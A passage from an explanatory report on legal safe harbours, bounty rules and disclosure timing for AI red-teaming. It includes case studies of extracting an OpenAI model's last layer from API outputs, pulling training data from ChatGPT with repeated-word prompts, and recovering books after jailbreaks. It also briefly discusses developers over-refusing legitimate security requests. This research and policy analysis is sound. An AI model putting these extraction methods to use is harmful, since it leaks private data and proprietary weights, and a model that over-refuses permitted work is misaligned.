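| Lawsuits by others | Company makes the tester's good faith known | Same, if the tester asks and the company has the information |
| Exposed private data | Stop, report, delete all copies | Taking sensitive data may forfeit protection |
| Rival products | No specific rule | Copying a system to build a competitor may forfeit protection |

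HackerOne's promise not to report a tester adds real protection, because a company that never sues can still call the police. Its definition of research is also fairly broad, covering an "unintended outcome" as well as flaws and vulnerabilities. That should include a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women. But testers must use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users, and a company might argue that a study of bias written for a newspaper has a different purpose.

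The main omission is account bans. A company could adopt the whole text, keep every promise in it, and still lock a researcher out of their account on the day it received their report.

The statement also doesn't establish who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. In its guidance to customers, HackerOne writes that a company should not decide this alone or withdraw protection retroactively, and that the two sides should look to common best practice if they disagree. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but the guidance isn't part of the company's promise to testers, who would have to persuade a court to read the two together.

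HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in every new programme. Customers have to opt in to the AI version, and doing so does not add any system to the programme's scope. A company could therefore display the AI badge while its programme listed only a website and a phone app, so testers also need to check which systems are listed.

It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the text. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs, Uber and the US Department of Defense as customers, but does not name any organisation that had adopted the AI safe harbour. Adopters show the badge on their programme pages, so testers can check one company at a time.

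Adopters can make promises only about AI systems that they own or control. Suppose the online shop with the leaky chatbot adopts HackerOne's text, and the chatbot runs on a model rented from an AI company. The shop can waive its own terms and right to sue, but not the AI company's terms or the rights of a customer whose address the tester has seen. The AI company may still close the account that sent the attack prompts, which could be the shop's own. If the AI company or the customer sues, the shop has promised only to make the tester's good faith known.

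HackerOne gives companies another reason to adopt its statements. Some privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, so authorising research in advance may help a company argue that a tester's access was not a reportable data breach. HackerOne says the law on this is uncertain. Customers may not care much whether the tester who read their records was authorised.

### What the large AI companies allow

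Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially. But the large American companies have converged on much the same rule for jailbreaks, which requires testers to get permission first.

OpenAI has the most developed set of programmes. Its 2024 bounty rules, published on the platform Bugcrowd, excluded jailbreaks from payment. But they extended OpenAI's safe harbour to model-behaviour research that followed the policy, so someone testing jailbreaks could still have some protection from a lawsuit. They also allowed occasional rewards for academic work on the disclosure of model weights or training data. Testers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days.

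OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty in March. It pays for attacks in which text planted by an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do harm, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways of evading an account ban. The programme follows the same rules as the security bounty with some additions, according to SecurityWeek, so the safe harbour probably carries over. One addition requires testers of connections between an agent and outside tools to obey the terms of any third party involved. OpenAI leaves testers to deal with this limit, which HackerOne's adopters also face.

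The new bounty still excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI runs private campaigns for particular dangers. Its biology bounty, which covered GPT-5.6, accepts only selected applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also vets and commissions a network of outside red teamers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibits jailbreaking its models to obtain harmful output without prior authorisation. The company gives that authorisation through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which HackerOne hosts. Participants look for universal jailbreaks in models with the company's stricter protections. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different questions.

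For conventional flaws, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the steps "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. Anthropic supports publication but asks to coordinate the timing, CyberScoop reported. Testers and companies can disagree about how much proof is "minimally required". In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Cathedral disagreed about the bounty rules after Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems.

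Since May 2024, Google's terms of service have prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection except as part of its own safety and bug-testing programmes. In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws, which pays for attacks that steal data or a model, or make a product take harmful actions. It sends reports of ordinary jailbreaks to its product feedback channels instead. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 similarly barred users from getting around the company's safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's permission.

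Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so researchers can download one and test it on a private computer without an account that Meta could close. The licence still applies, and Meta's policy for recent Llama models prohibits deliberately circumventing their safety measures. By 2024, Meta's bounty programme had invited reports of training data extracted from Llama 2, but Meta decided at its own discretion whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

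The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. In most of that work, at OpenAI and elsewhere, the company chooses either the testers or the subject they test. Such testing can be very good, but the 2024 proposal was meant for people who would never be invited, and their situation on jailbreaks has changed less than the number of new programmes suggests.

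### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the nearest thing to a technical safe harbour. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

Companies that sign the chapter agree to give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. This includes the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. They must also refrain from "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing. That covers account bans, which HackerOne's text does not, as well as lawsuits.

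The evaluators' duties are much like those in the 2024 proposal. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, put the public at serious risk, or use their findings as a threat. They must not deliberately access confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they must collect only what is necessary, share none of it, and delete it as soon as the law allows. This is more practical than requiring immediate deletion, because evaluators may have to keep some of the data as evidence.

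Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. It can delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. Thirty business days is about six weeks, roughly half the 90 days usual in software security.

The promise applies to evaluators the company admits under its published criteria, so it doesn't protect a student with an ordinary account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign.

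### Portugal, Belgium, Germany and Britain

A statute can do something that no company can, which is to protect a tester whose target has promised nothing. Portugal did this with Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025 and in force since April 2026. It added an article to the country's cybercrime law under which certain acts of illegal access and illegal interception are not punishable, if the person meets all of these conditions:

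- The sole aim is to find vulnerabilities that the tester did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them.
- The tester seeks no financial gain beyond normal professional pay.
- The tester reports the flaw immediately to the system's owner, to whoever is responsible for any personal data involved, and to the national cybersecurity centre.
- The tester does only what is necessary to find the flaw, without disrupting services, altering or deleting data, or breaking data-protection law.
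- The tester keeps any data obtained confidential, and deletes it within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw.

The article also rules out methods including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, other social engineering, malware and password theft. Testing with the owner's consent is also exempt, though the tester must still report any vulnerability to the national centre. The exemption should help bug bounty hunters, whose hope of a reward might otherwise count as financial gain.

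The drafters had servers in mind, and some of the conditions are hard to apply to language models. Social engineering means manipulating a person, but a tester who invents a story to get a chatbot to reveal a customer's file is manipulating a machine in a very similar way. A Portuguese court could rule either way on whether that counts as social engineering.

The ten-day deadline for deletion runs from the repair, but a company may never remove a memorised phone number from a model's weights. If a filter that blocks the number counts as a repair, the ten days begin when the company installs it. Otherwise, the tester has no fixed date for deletion under this article, although data-protection law would still limit how long they could keep the number.

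Belgium introduced its protection for ethical hackers earlier, in February 2023, and revised it in a cybersecurity law of April 2024. The tester must have no intention to defraud or cause harm, and must go no further than is necessary and proportionate. The tester must send a short notice to the organisation and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of discovering a possible flaw, and a full report within 72 hours, whereas the Portuguese law requires a report immediately. The tester may not publish without the centre's permission. To test a few sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services, the tester needs a written agreement beforehand.

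A 24-hour deadline is easy to apply when somebody finds an open database, but harder when researchers send a chatbot a million prompts over several weeks and sort through the answers later. Those researchers would be safer sending the short notice at the first credible sign of a leak and finishing the analysis afterwards.

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft of a similar law. Access to a computer would not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone able to fix it, and did no more than was necessary. The draft required only the intention to report and set no deadline in hours. The governing coalition collapsed within days, before parliament could pass the law. The parties that formed the next government in 2025 promised in their coalition agreement to give security researchers legal certainty while preventing abuse.

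Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no public-interest defence, so a researcher who knowingly gains unauthorised access commits an offence whatever the motive. Security companies have campaigned for years to change this. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, as security minister, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Until Parliament enacts one, a tester in Britain needs the owner's authorisation, which a company's safe harbour provides.

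The Portuguese and Belgian protections concern criminal liability under national law. An AI company may still close a Portuguese researcher's account for breaking its terms. If the servers are in Virginia, an American court applying the CFAA does not have to follow a Portuguese exemption. All of these measures deal with security flaws, so they offer little to someone testing for bias or dangerous advice, who is more likely to need protection from an account ban.

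### Ten American state bills

American state legislatures have considered many AI safety bills since 2025, and these could sensibly have included a safe harbour for researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in August. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten protects good-faith researchers or creates a new offence for them. The bills regulate large developers, which must typically publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents.

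The review mainly covers people who use an advanced model to test other systems, and only indirectly those who test the model itself. The concern is that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests that look like hacking, including those from a professional with a signed contract. Michigan's bill, for example, lists a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the risks, with no exception for authorised work.

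The bills' thresholds seem to exclude ordinary security tests. Michigan's bill applies to events that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any such test would cause. Disclose.io replies that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, and so will block harmless requests too. It presents this as an inference, which is fair, because AI companies were already refusing such requests before any of the bills existed. Showing that the laws made a difference would require refusal rates from before and after them.

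Several of the bills, including California's law, instead concern a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. That plainly excludes a human tester who directs the work, but it is less clear whether it excludes an AI agent that runs an authorised test by itself overnight.

Connecticut's law handles authorised testing best. It defines a cyberattack as access that impairs data or a system and is either unauthorised or beyond the authorisation granted. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, whoever or whatever carries it out. But the definition only limits the risks a developer must plan for. It does not stop the developer from treating an authorised test as misuse and closing the tester's account.

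## Part of OpenAI's model weights, extracted with permission

Most of the promises and laws described so far protect testers who have no agreement of their own with the company they test. Around the end of 2023, a team of 14 researchers, nine of them at Google DeepMind, asked for and got OpenAI's permission to extract part of its models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reports that the team recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models and measured the size of three more, using the API through which paying customers' software sends queries to a model. OpenAI and Google have since changed the interfaces that made this possible, and OpenAI has retired the five models. The way the team handled the weights is still a useful example.

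### Why a model's outputs reveal its last layer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each prompt it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. It then multiplies the hidden state h by a grid of weights W to get z = Wh, a list with one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes the token more likely to come next. W has one row per token and is the model's last layer, also called the projection matrix.

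The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Early LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The last layer therefore turns a short list of numbers into a longer one without adding information.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The table gives each token's row of W and its score for three prompts. For prompt A, the score of "sat" is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8.

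| Token | Row of W | Prompt A: h = (3, 2) | Prompt B: h = (1, 4) | Prompt C: h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| sat | (2, 1) | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| ran | (1, −1) | 1 | −3 | 5 |

A tester sees only the scores, but can check row by row that column C is twice column A minus column B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because every possible hidden state is a mixture of (3, 2) and (1, 4). The five scores could vary in five independent ways but vary in only two, so the tester learns that the hidden dimension is two.

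The same holds at any size. If the tester puts the scores from many prompts side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q, meaning the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others, cannot exceed the hidden dimension. With enough varied prompts, the rank normally equals the hidden dimension.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is a perfect mixture. Testers use singular value decomposition, a calculation that measures how much the columns vary in each independent direction. They then look for a sudden drop in that variation. Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models whose widths they could look up. For one with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, it came at 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary numerical precision that model varies in only 757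 directions.

The calculation also recovers W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix G. The tester gets WG and can't determine G, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh. For example, doubling every number in the toy model's W and halving every hidden state leaves all the scores the same. WG still gives the tester detailed knowledge of the layer, such as the fact that the row for "fish" is the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog", which is true in every version of the toy matrix.

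The method recovers only the last layer. The earlier layers apply nonlinear operations as well as linear ones, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows that different earlier layers can produce exactly the same scores. In Khilar's small test model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one earlier matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. Khilar has not proved this for realistic models, so the result is good evidence of a barrier but doesn't rule out every other approach.

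### What the team obtained

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate, not run) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate, not run) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate, not run) |

Extracting the whole projection matrices of ada and babbage cost less than $20 in total. After the team aligned its copies with the real weights to remove the ambiguity, the typical error was below 0.0007. For comparison, a random matrix was off by about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

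The paper's summary puts the cost of extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix at under $2,000, but that estimate is for the "instruct" version, and the estimate for the chat version is four times as high. Carlini and colleagues also write, misleadingly, that both the measurement and the full extraction worked on all five models. They say in a note to their results that they did not implement the full extraction on three of them, "to preserve security of the weights".

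### From permission to publication

In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described how he got permission. He first asked Google's lawyers whether he could steal OpenAI's models, and they refused. They later said he could if OpenAI agreed. People he knew at OpenAI said yes, as long as he deleted everything afterwards, and OpenAI's general counsel put that in writing at his request. The team ran the attack only after the lawyers on both sides had settled the terms.

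OpenAI, which owned the models, gave written permission in advance, through someone with clear authority to do so. Few testers could arrange this so easily, and a student with the same idea might never have got a reply. Carlini knew whom to write to, and one of his co-authors, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI.

Carlini and colleagues had permission for five named models and kept to them. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, but the team explains that it chose the five because it had no advance permission for any other production models.

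OpenAI had allowed the team to attempt extraction on the GPT-3.5 models, but the team measured only their width and estimated what the rest of the extraction would cost. Measuring the width takes much less data, because it requires scores for only slightly more tokens than the width. In the toy example, three of the five tokens would do. The measurement was enough to show that the flaw affected those models, so stopping there was data minimisation applied to weights. The saved scores were still sensitive, because anyone who had them could compute the matching rows of W, up to the usual ambiguity.

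OpenAI then confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Only OpenAI could do this, and its confirmation mattered because the method had missed the official figure for GPT-2 Small by 11. The error figures for ada and babbage also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because calculating them required comparison with the real weights.

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and the team agreed. According to Carlini, the condition OpenAI set beforehand was deletion. The request to withhold the widths seems to have come later, during disclosure. If so, the team took some risk by starting without an agreement on what it could publish, because a company that dislikes a result is in a strong position once the tester depends on it for confirmation.

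Carlini and colleagues published the other three widths, reasoning that disclosure would do no harm because OpenAI had deprecated those models. OpenAI did shut down ada and babbage on 4 January 2024. But *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, gives babbage-002 as the recommended replacement for ada and dates babbage-002's own retirement notice to September 2025. So one of the three published widths belonged to a model that OpenAI was still selling. Presumably OpenAI didn't mind because the model was small and of little interest to competitors.

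Finally, the team deleted its data, which limited a later experiment. The researchers devised a test that shows which of two common methods a model uses to normalise its hidden state (rescale it to a standard length). They ran it on the scores they had saved from ada and babbage, but they could not run it on GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted those scores for security reasons, which they note with regret. They had evidently destroyed the most sensitive data first, which is sensible. Outsiders cannot check that the deletion was complete. That is tolerable for one layer that can't run on its own, but it would be weak protection for a complete set of weights.

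### Notice and the changes to the interfaces

The team had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no practical use for it until October 2023, according to its blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). It built a working version in November. In December it notified every service it knew to be vulnerable, including one or two it has never named, and several others that a variant of the attack might affect. It gave them the customary 90 days to fix the problem. Google changed its interface, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team published that month.

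OpenAI could give permission only for its own models, but the researchers reasonably notified other companies too, because the same design choice exposed them and they could not have protected themselves without being told. Longpre, Appel and their co-authors later proposed a centre to pass on reports of shared flaws, which the researchers had to do themselves in this case.

Both companies responded by restricting customers' ability to combine two API options in a single query. Anthropic was never vulnerable because it had never offered one of those options. The restriction makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible, and it took a useful function away from honest customers. Carlini told Latent Space that some people were unhappy about this. He also saw it as one of the first times that an attack of this kind had led the builders of a real AI system to make it less useful.

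*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that in October 2025 customers could still work out the probability of any token through two of OpenAI's interfaces. The paper also tests how far an outsider could reduce the ambiguity in a recovered layer. Because models normalise their hidden states, the scores lie on a stretched sphere, and its shape reveals more about W. The researchers recovered that shape for a model with a width of 64, but the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. For large models, an outsider is likely to be left with the less exact version that Carlini's team obtained.

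### A published estimate of the withheld number

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, at the University of Southern California, found the weakness independently while OpenAI and Google were preparing their repairs. Between 1 and 19 February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), published in March, estimates the model's width at 4,096 and puts the cost of learning such details at under $1,000. It mentions neither permission from OpenAI nor advance notice to it.

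The estimate is less certain than it looks. The measurement pointed to a width between 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers rounded it down to 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two and because faulty outputs can only raise the reading. The point about faulty outputs is sound, and about 500 of them would explain the whole gap. But designers don't always choose powers of two. The width of babbage-002 is 1,536, which is three times 512. Nine times 512 is 4,608, which falls within the measured range, so the unrounded reading may have been closer to the truth.

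Finlayson and colleagues also tested a different version of the model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. OpenAI's request covered the instruct and 1106 versions. All three may well have had the same width, but the researchers warn that the model's size could have changed over time.

They inferred from the model's width of 4,096 that it probably used around 7 billion parameters, or weights, for each token, as other models of that width do. Given those figures and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the last layer would contain roughly 410 million weights, or 6 per cent of the total.

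Finlayson and colleagues defend publication by arguing that customers benefit more than providers lose. The space in which a model's outputs lie works as a signature, so a customer who records it can tell when a company has changed the model without announcing it. An auditor can use the signature to catch a firm that sells access to somebody else's open model in breach of the licence. They also argue that knowing the width doesn't let a competitor recover the layer or improve its own model. They would therefore have left the interfaces as they were.

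The case for the signature's uses is persuasive, but none of them requires publishing the width. An auditor, for example, can compare outputs from two dates without disclosing the model's size. The estimate of 7 billion parameters, however, gives competitors an idea of what the model costs to run, which OpenAI had chosen not to reveal.

The lack of notice probably did little harm, because OpenAI had already changed its interface by the time the second paper appeared. The three researchers had no special agreement with OpenAI, so unlike Carlini's team, they had not promised secrecy. That probably put them in a stronger position under American trade-secret law, although the terms of service still applied to them.

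### What the withholding achieved

Leaving the number out of the paper did little to keep the approximate size secret. Within weeks, people who had never heard OpenAI's request independently published a rough figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. Carlini and colleagues cite this discovery as a reason to publish such attacks, since malicious users are likely to find them too. It is an equally good reason to doubt that withholding a number from a paper protects much.

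OpenAI did keep the public from knowing the answer for certain. The first paper reports that its method gave the right answer for GPT-3.5 but omits the answer itself, and nobody with access to the model has publicly confirmed the figure in the second paper. A competitor planning its own model would probably find the rough figure good enough, so the secrecy had little commercial value.

The team gained more from the arrangement than OpenAI did. By withholding two numbers, it kept the cooperation of a company that had allowed the attack and checked the results. The paper lost little scientific value, because its argument depends on whether the extraction worked, not on how wide a particular model was. Withholding would be harder to justify if the missing result were the paper's main finding, such as how often a model leaks medical records.

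The published accounts give no end date for the secrecy. OpenAI had scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and by 18 November it no longer listed either among its upcoming retirements. The withheld numbers should now be harmless too, by the same reasoning that allowed the team to publish the widths of ada and babbage. A written agreement at the start could have allowed publication once the model had been retired.

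## Memorised text recovered from production chatbots, and when to publish

OpenAI could agree to the extraction of its own weights and ask the testers to delete them. Memorised text is harder to deal with because it often belongs to, or describes, people who don't know about the test. Nicholas Carlini and Eric Wallace, who both worked on the weights project, had met this problem a few months earlier as part of the team that recovered thousands of passages of ChatGPT's training data, including strangers' contact details (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*).

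### ChatGPT's training data

After a language model has learned from its training text, developers train it further to answer questions helpfully and refuse some requests. In 2023 this second stage seemed to have almost completely stopped chatbots from repeating memorised text. When gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, was given random scraps of web text to continue, only 0.02 per cent of its output belonged to long copied passages.

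The team then found that a repetitive request made the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce text like the web pages in its original training data. Much of this text was nonsense, but copied passages appeared about 150 times as often as before. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 different copied passages. The longest, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. Others included poems, computer code, explicit material, a bitcoin address and the personal details of dozens of people.

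Nasr and colleagues estimate that with a bigger budget they could have recovered about a gigabyte of memorised text from ChatGPT. The estimate is rough because it assumes that ChatGPT would have kept yielding new passages the way GPT-Neo, an open model, did.

The team was measuring how often the flaw occurred, so it had far more recovered text to protect than someone looking for a single bug would.

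### Checking the matches and masking personal details

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers could not check the model's output against it. They combined four public collections of text, about nine terabytes in total, and built an index to search them. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. To choose that length, they checked news articles written after the collections were made and found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, excluding direct quotations. They doubled that figure to be safe.

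This method misses many matches. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web, while the index had found only 70.

The researchers used the same index to check for personal data. They searched 15,000 outputs, using search patterns and a language model, for anything that looked like a phone number, address, birthday or similar detail, then looked up each candidate to see whether it was real or invented. They found real memorised details in 16.9 per cent of all the outputs, and in 85.8 per cent of those that had seemed to contain personal details.

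The 16.9 per cent figure applies to ChatGPT under attack, not in ordinary use. The category was broad and included fax numbers and web addresses, some of which presumably belonged to businesses. Still, checking the details against public data confirmed the leak without disturbing anyone.

The paper prints the 100 longest passages with sensitive information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, masked. This protects less than it seems to, because the words around a masked number are an exact copy of text from the web. A reader can paste them into a search engine and may well find the original page with the number on it. That matters for a private person's email signature, though hardly for a bank's disclaimer. Describing such a signature would be safer than printing it with a gap.

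Nasr and colleagues describe telling the models' developers, but not the people whose details they recovered. It is hard to blame them, because the only obvious way to contact many of those people was through the leaked address, which would have meant making further use of data the testers were trying not to use.

### From discovery to repair

According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the model's strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper. On 31 July the team matched the output against a public dataset and realised it was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The researchers thank OpenAI for working with them on the fix but do not mention having its permission for the test.

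The month between understanding the flaw and reporting it seems long for a leak of personal data. A tester relying on Belgium's law would have had 24 hours to send a first notice. In early August, other people posted the strange behaviour on Twitter without realising what the text was. The method was therefore public before OpenAI knew why it mattered, and the 90 days of silence kept only the explanation secret.

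By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had begun to filter prompts that repeated a single token many times, according to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that, within days, ChatGPT was also flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* noted that the written terms did not explicitly ban them.

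The researchers distinguish between an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, and the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. OpenAI had blocked the exploit, but a filter on prompts does not fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised its training data and could stop behaving as its later training had taught it to.

One of the team's experiments shows how well chatbot training can hide memorised text. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked and gave the model all but the end of each. It completed only 3.5 per cent correctly, while a closely related OpenAI model that was not trained for conversation completed 75 per cent. An auditor who tested the chatbot in the ordinary way would have wrongly concluded that it had memorised very little.

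Later work supports the researchers' warning. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. *Finetuning Activates Verbatim Recall of Copyrighted Books in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training can bring back word-for-word recall of books, despite the safeguards companies rely on to prevent it.

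### Four chatbots and thirteen books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract particular texts rather than collect whatever memorised text the models produced. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the exact continuation. If that worked, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many random variations of the request, a simple jailbreak.

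The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs exclude the jailbreak attempts.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Jailbreak attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 0 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 0 | $8.16 |

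These percentages are conservative, because the researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. Even the 4 per cent recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but it produced more text when the researchers started afresh at each chapter and repeated requests it had refused.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the models to have learned it, and recovered none of its text. They warn against ranking the companies by these figures, because they adjusted the settings for each model and mostly report a single run.

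To measure the copying, the researchers compared the models' output with the original books, which they took from Books3, a collection that had circulated by torrent. They kept their copy on a university computing cluster for research only. They therefore held two sets of copyrighted text, the extracted passages and the books themselves.

The paper shows only short extracts from *The Hobbit* and *The Catcher in the Rye*, and the researchers did not distribute the longer outputs from books still in copyright. They did release the full output for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright in the United States, marked up against the original. Readers can judge how accurate the copying is without receiving copyrighted text. This is neater than masking, but it has no equivalent for personal data such as phone numbers, which don't become safe to publish after a fixed term.

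The researchers told all four companies on 9 September 2025 that they would publish after 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message, and the paper records no reply from xAI. On 29 November the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available on Anthropic's chat service. They do not claim that their report was the reason, and companies regularly replace old models. Although the method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on 9 December, the researchers published in January.

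Publishing was reasonable. As the researchers acknowledge, there are easier ways to pirate a book, and few people would spend $120 on an imperfect copy of *Harry Potter*. A method for recovering a chosen person's medical history would need more caution.

Telling only the developer also favours one side when the developer may be liable. With an ordinary software bug, researchers keep quiet to protect users while the company repairs it. Here the companies had, for three months, relevant evidence that was unavailable to the authors and publishers who might sue them. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in two American copyright cases had noted the lack of good evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. A German court, in a ruling that OpenAI has appealed, found that text memorised inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. Copyright suits last for years,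 so the delay probably did little harm.

### Where the 90 days come from

Both teams cited the policy of Project Zero, a group at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software. The practice of coordinating repairs is older, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports to affected companies since 1988. A deadline adds pressure because the company knows the details will come out whether or not it has acted.

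When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day deadline to the rest of its researchers, it noted that Yahoo also allowed 90 days and that ZDI, another group that handles vulnerability reports, allowed 120. It argued mainly that attackers invest far more than defenders in finding flaws, so sophisticated attackers often already know about a serious flaw in a popular product. Long secrecy would then mostly keep the information from the people who need to protect themselves. This argument supports having a deadline but doesn't show that it should be 90 days.

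Project Zero has since added exceptions to the policy. If a company repairs a flaw in time, Project Zero normally gives users another 30 days to install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days to repair it, according to Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the group names the company and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details until the usual date.

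The 90-day disclosure deadline works well for software. By 2020, companies were fixing 97.7 per cent of flaws within 90 days of Project Zero reporting them, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero’s Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*.

### Why the custom fits trained weights badly

A memorised phone number is harder to remove than an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can usually fix by changing the faulty code and releasing a new version. The weights that store the number also affect much of the model's other output, so developers can't easily edit them. The surest remedy is to remove the number from the training data and train a new model, which a company is unlikely to do because of one report. Removing duplicates from the data before training may not prevent leaks either, since the open models trained this way that Nasr's team tested leaked almost as much as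 the others.

A company can add a filter in 90 days, but Google already had one against reciting copyrighted text, and Ahmed's team got round it. This weakens the usual reason for thinking that publication is safe once the deadline has passed. Published details of a repaired software flaw are useful mainly against people who have not updated, but if the company has only added a filter, attackers can learn from the details that the text is still there and that a different request might retrieve it.

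Waiting longer would not help much, though, because the text will still be in the weights after 180 days. It is better to base the decision on how much the publication would reveal. Researchers can usually announce that a model leaks, and how often, without publishing the working prompts or the leaked text. Where the leak could hurt particular people, they have good reason to withhold the method for well over 90 days.

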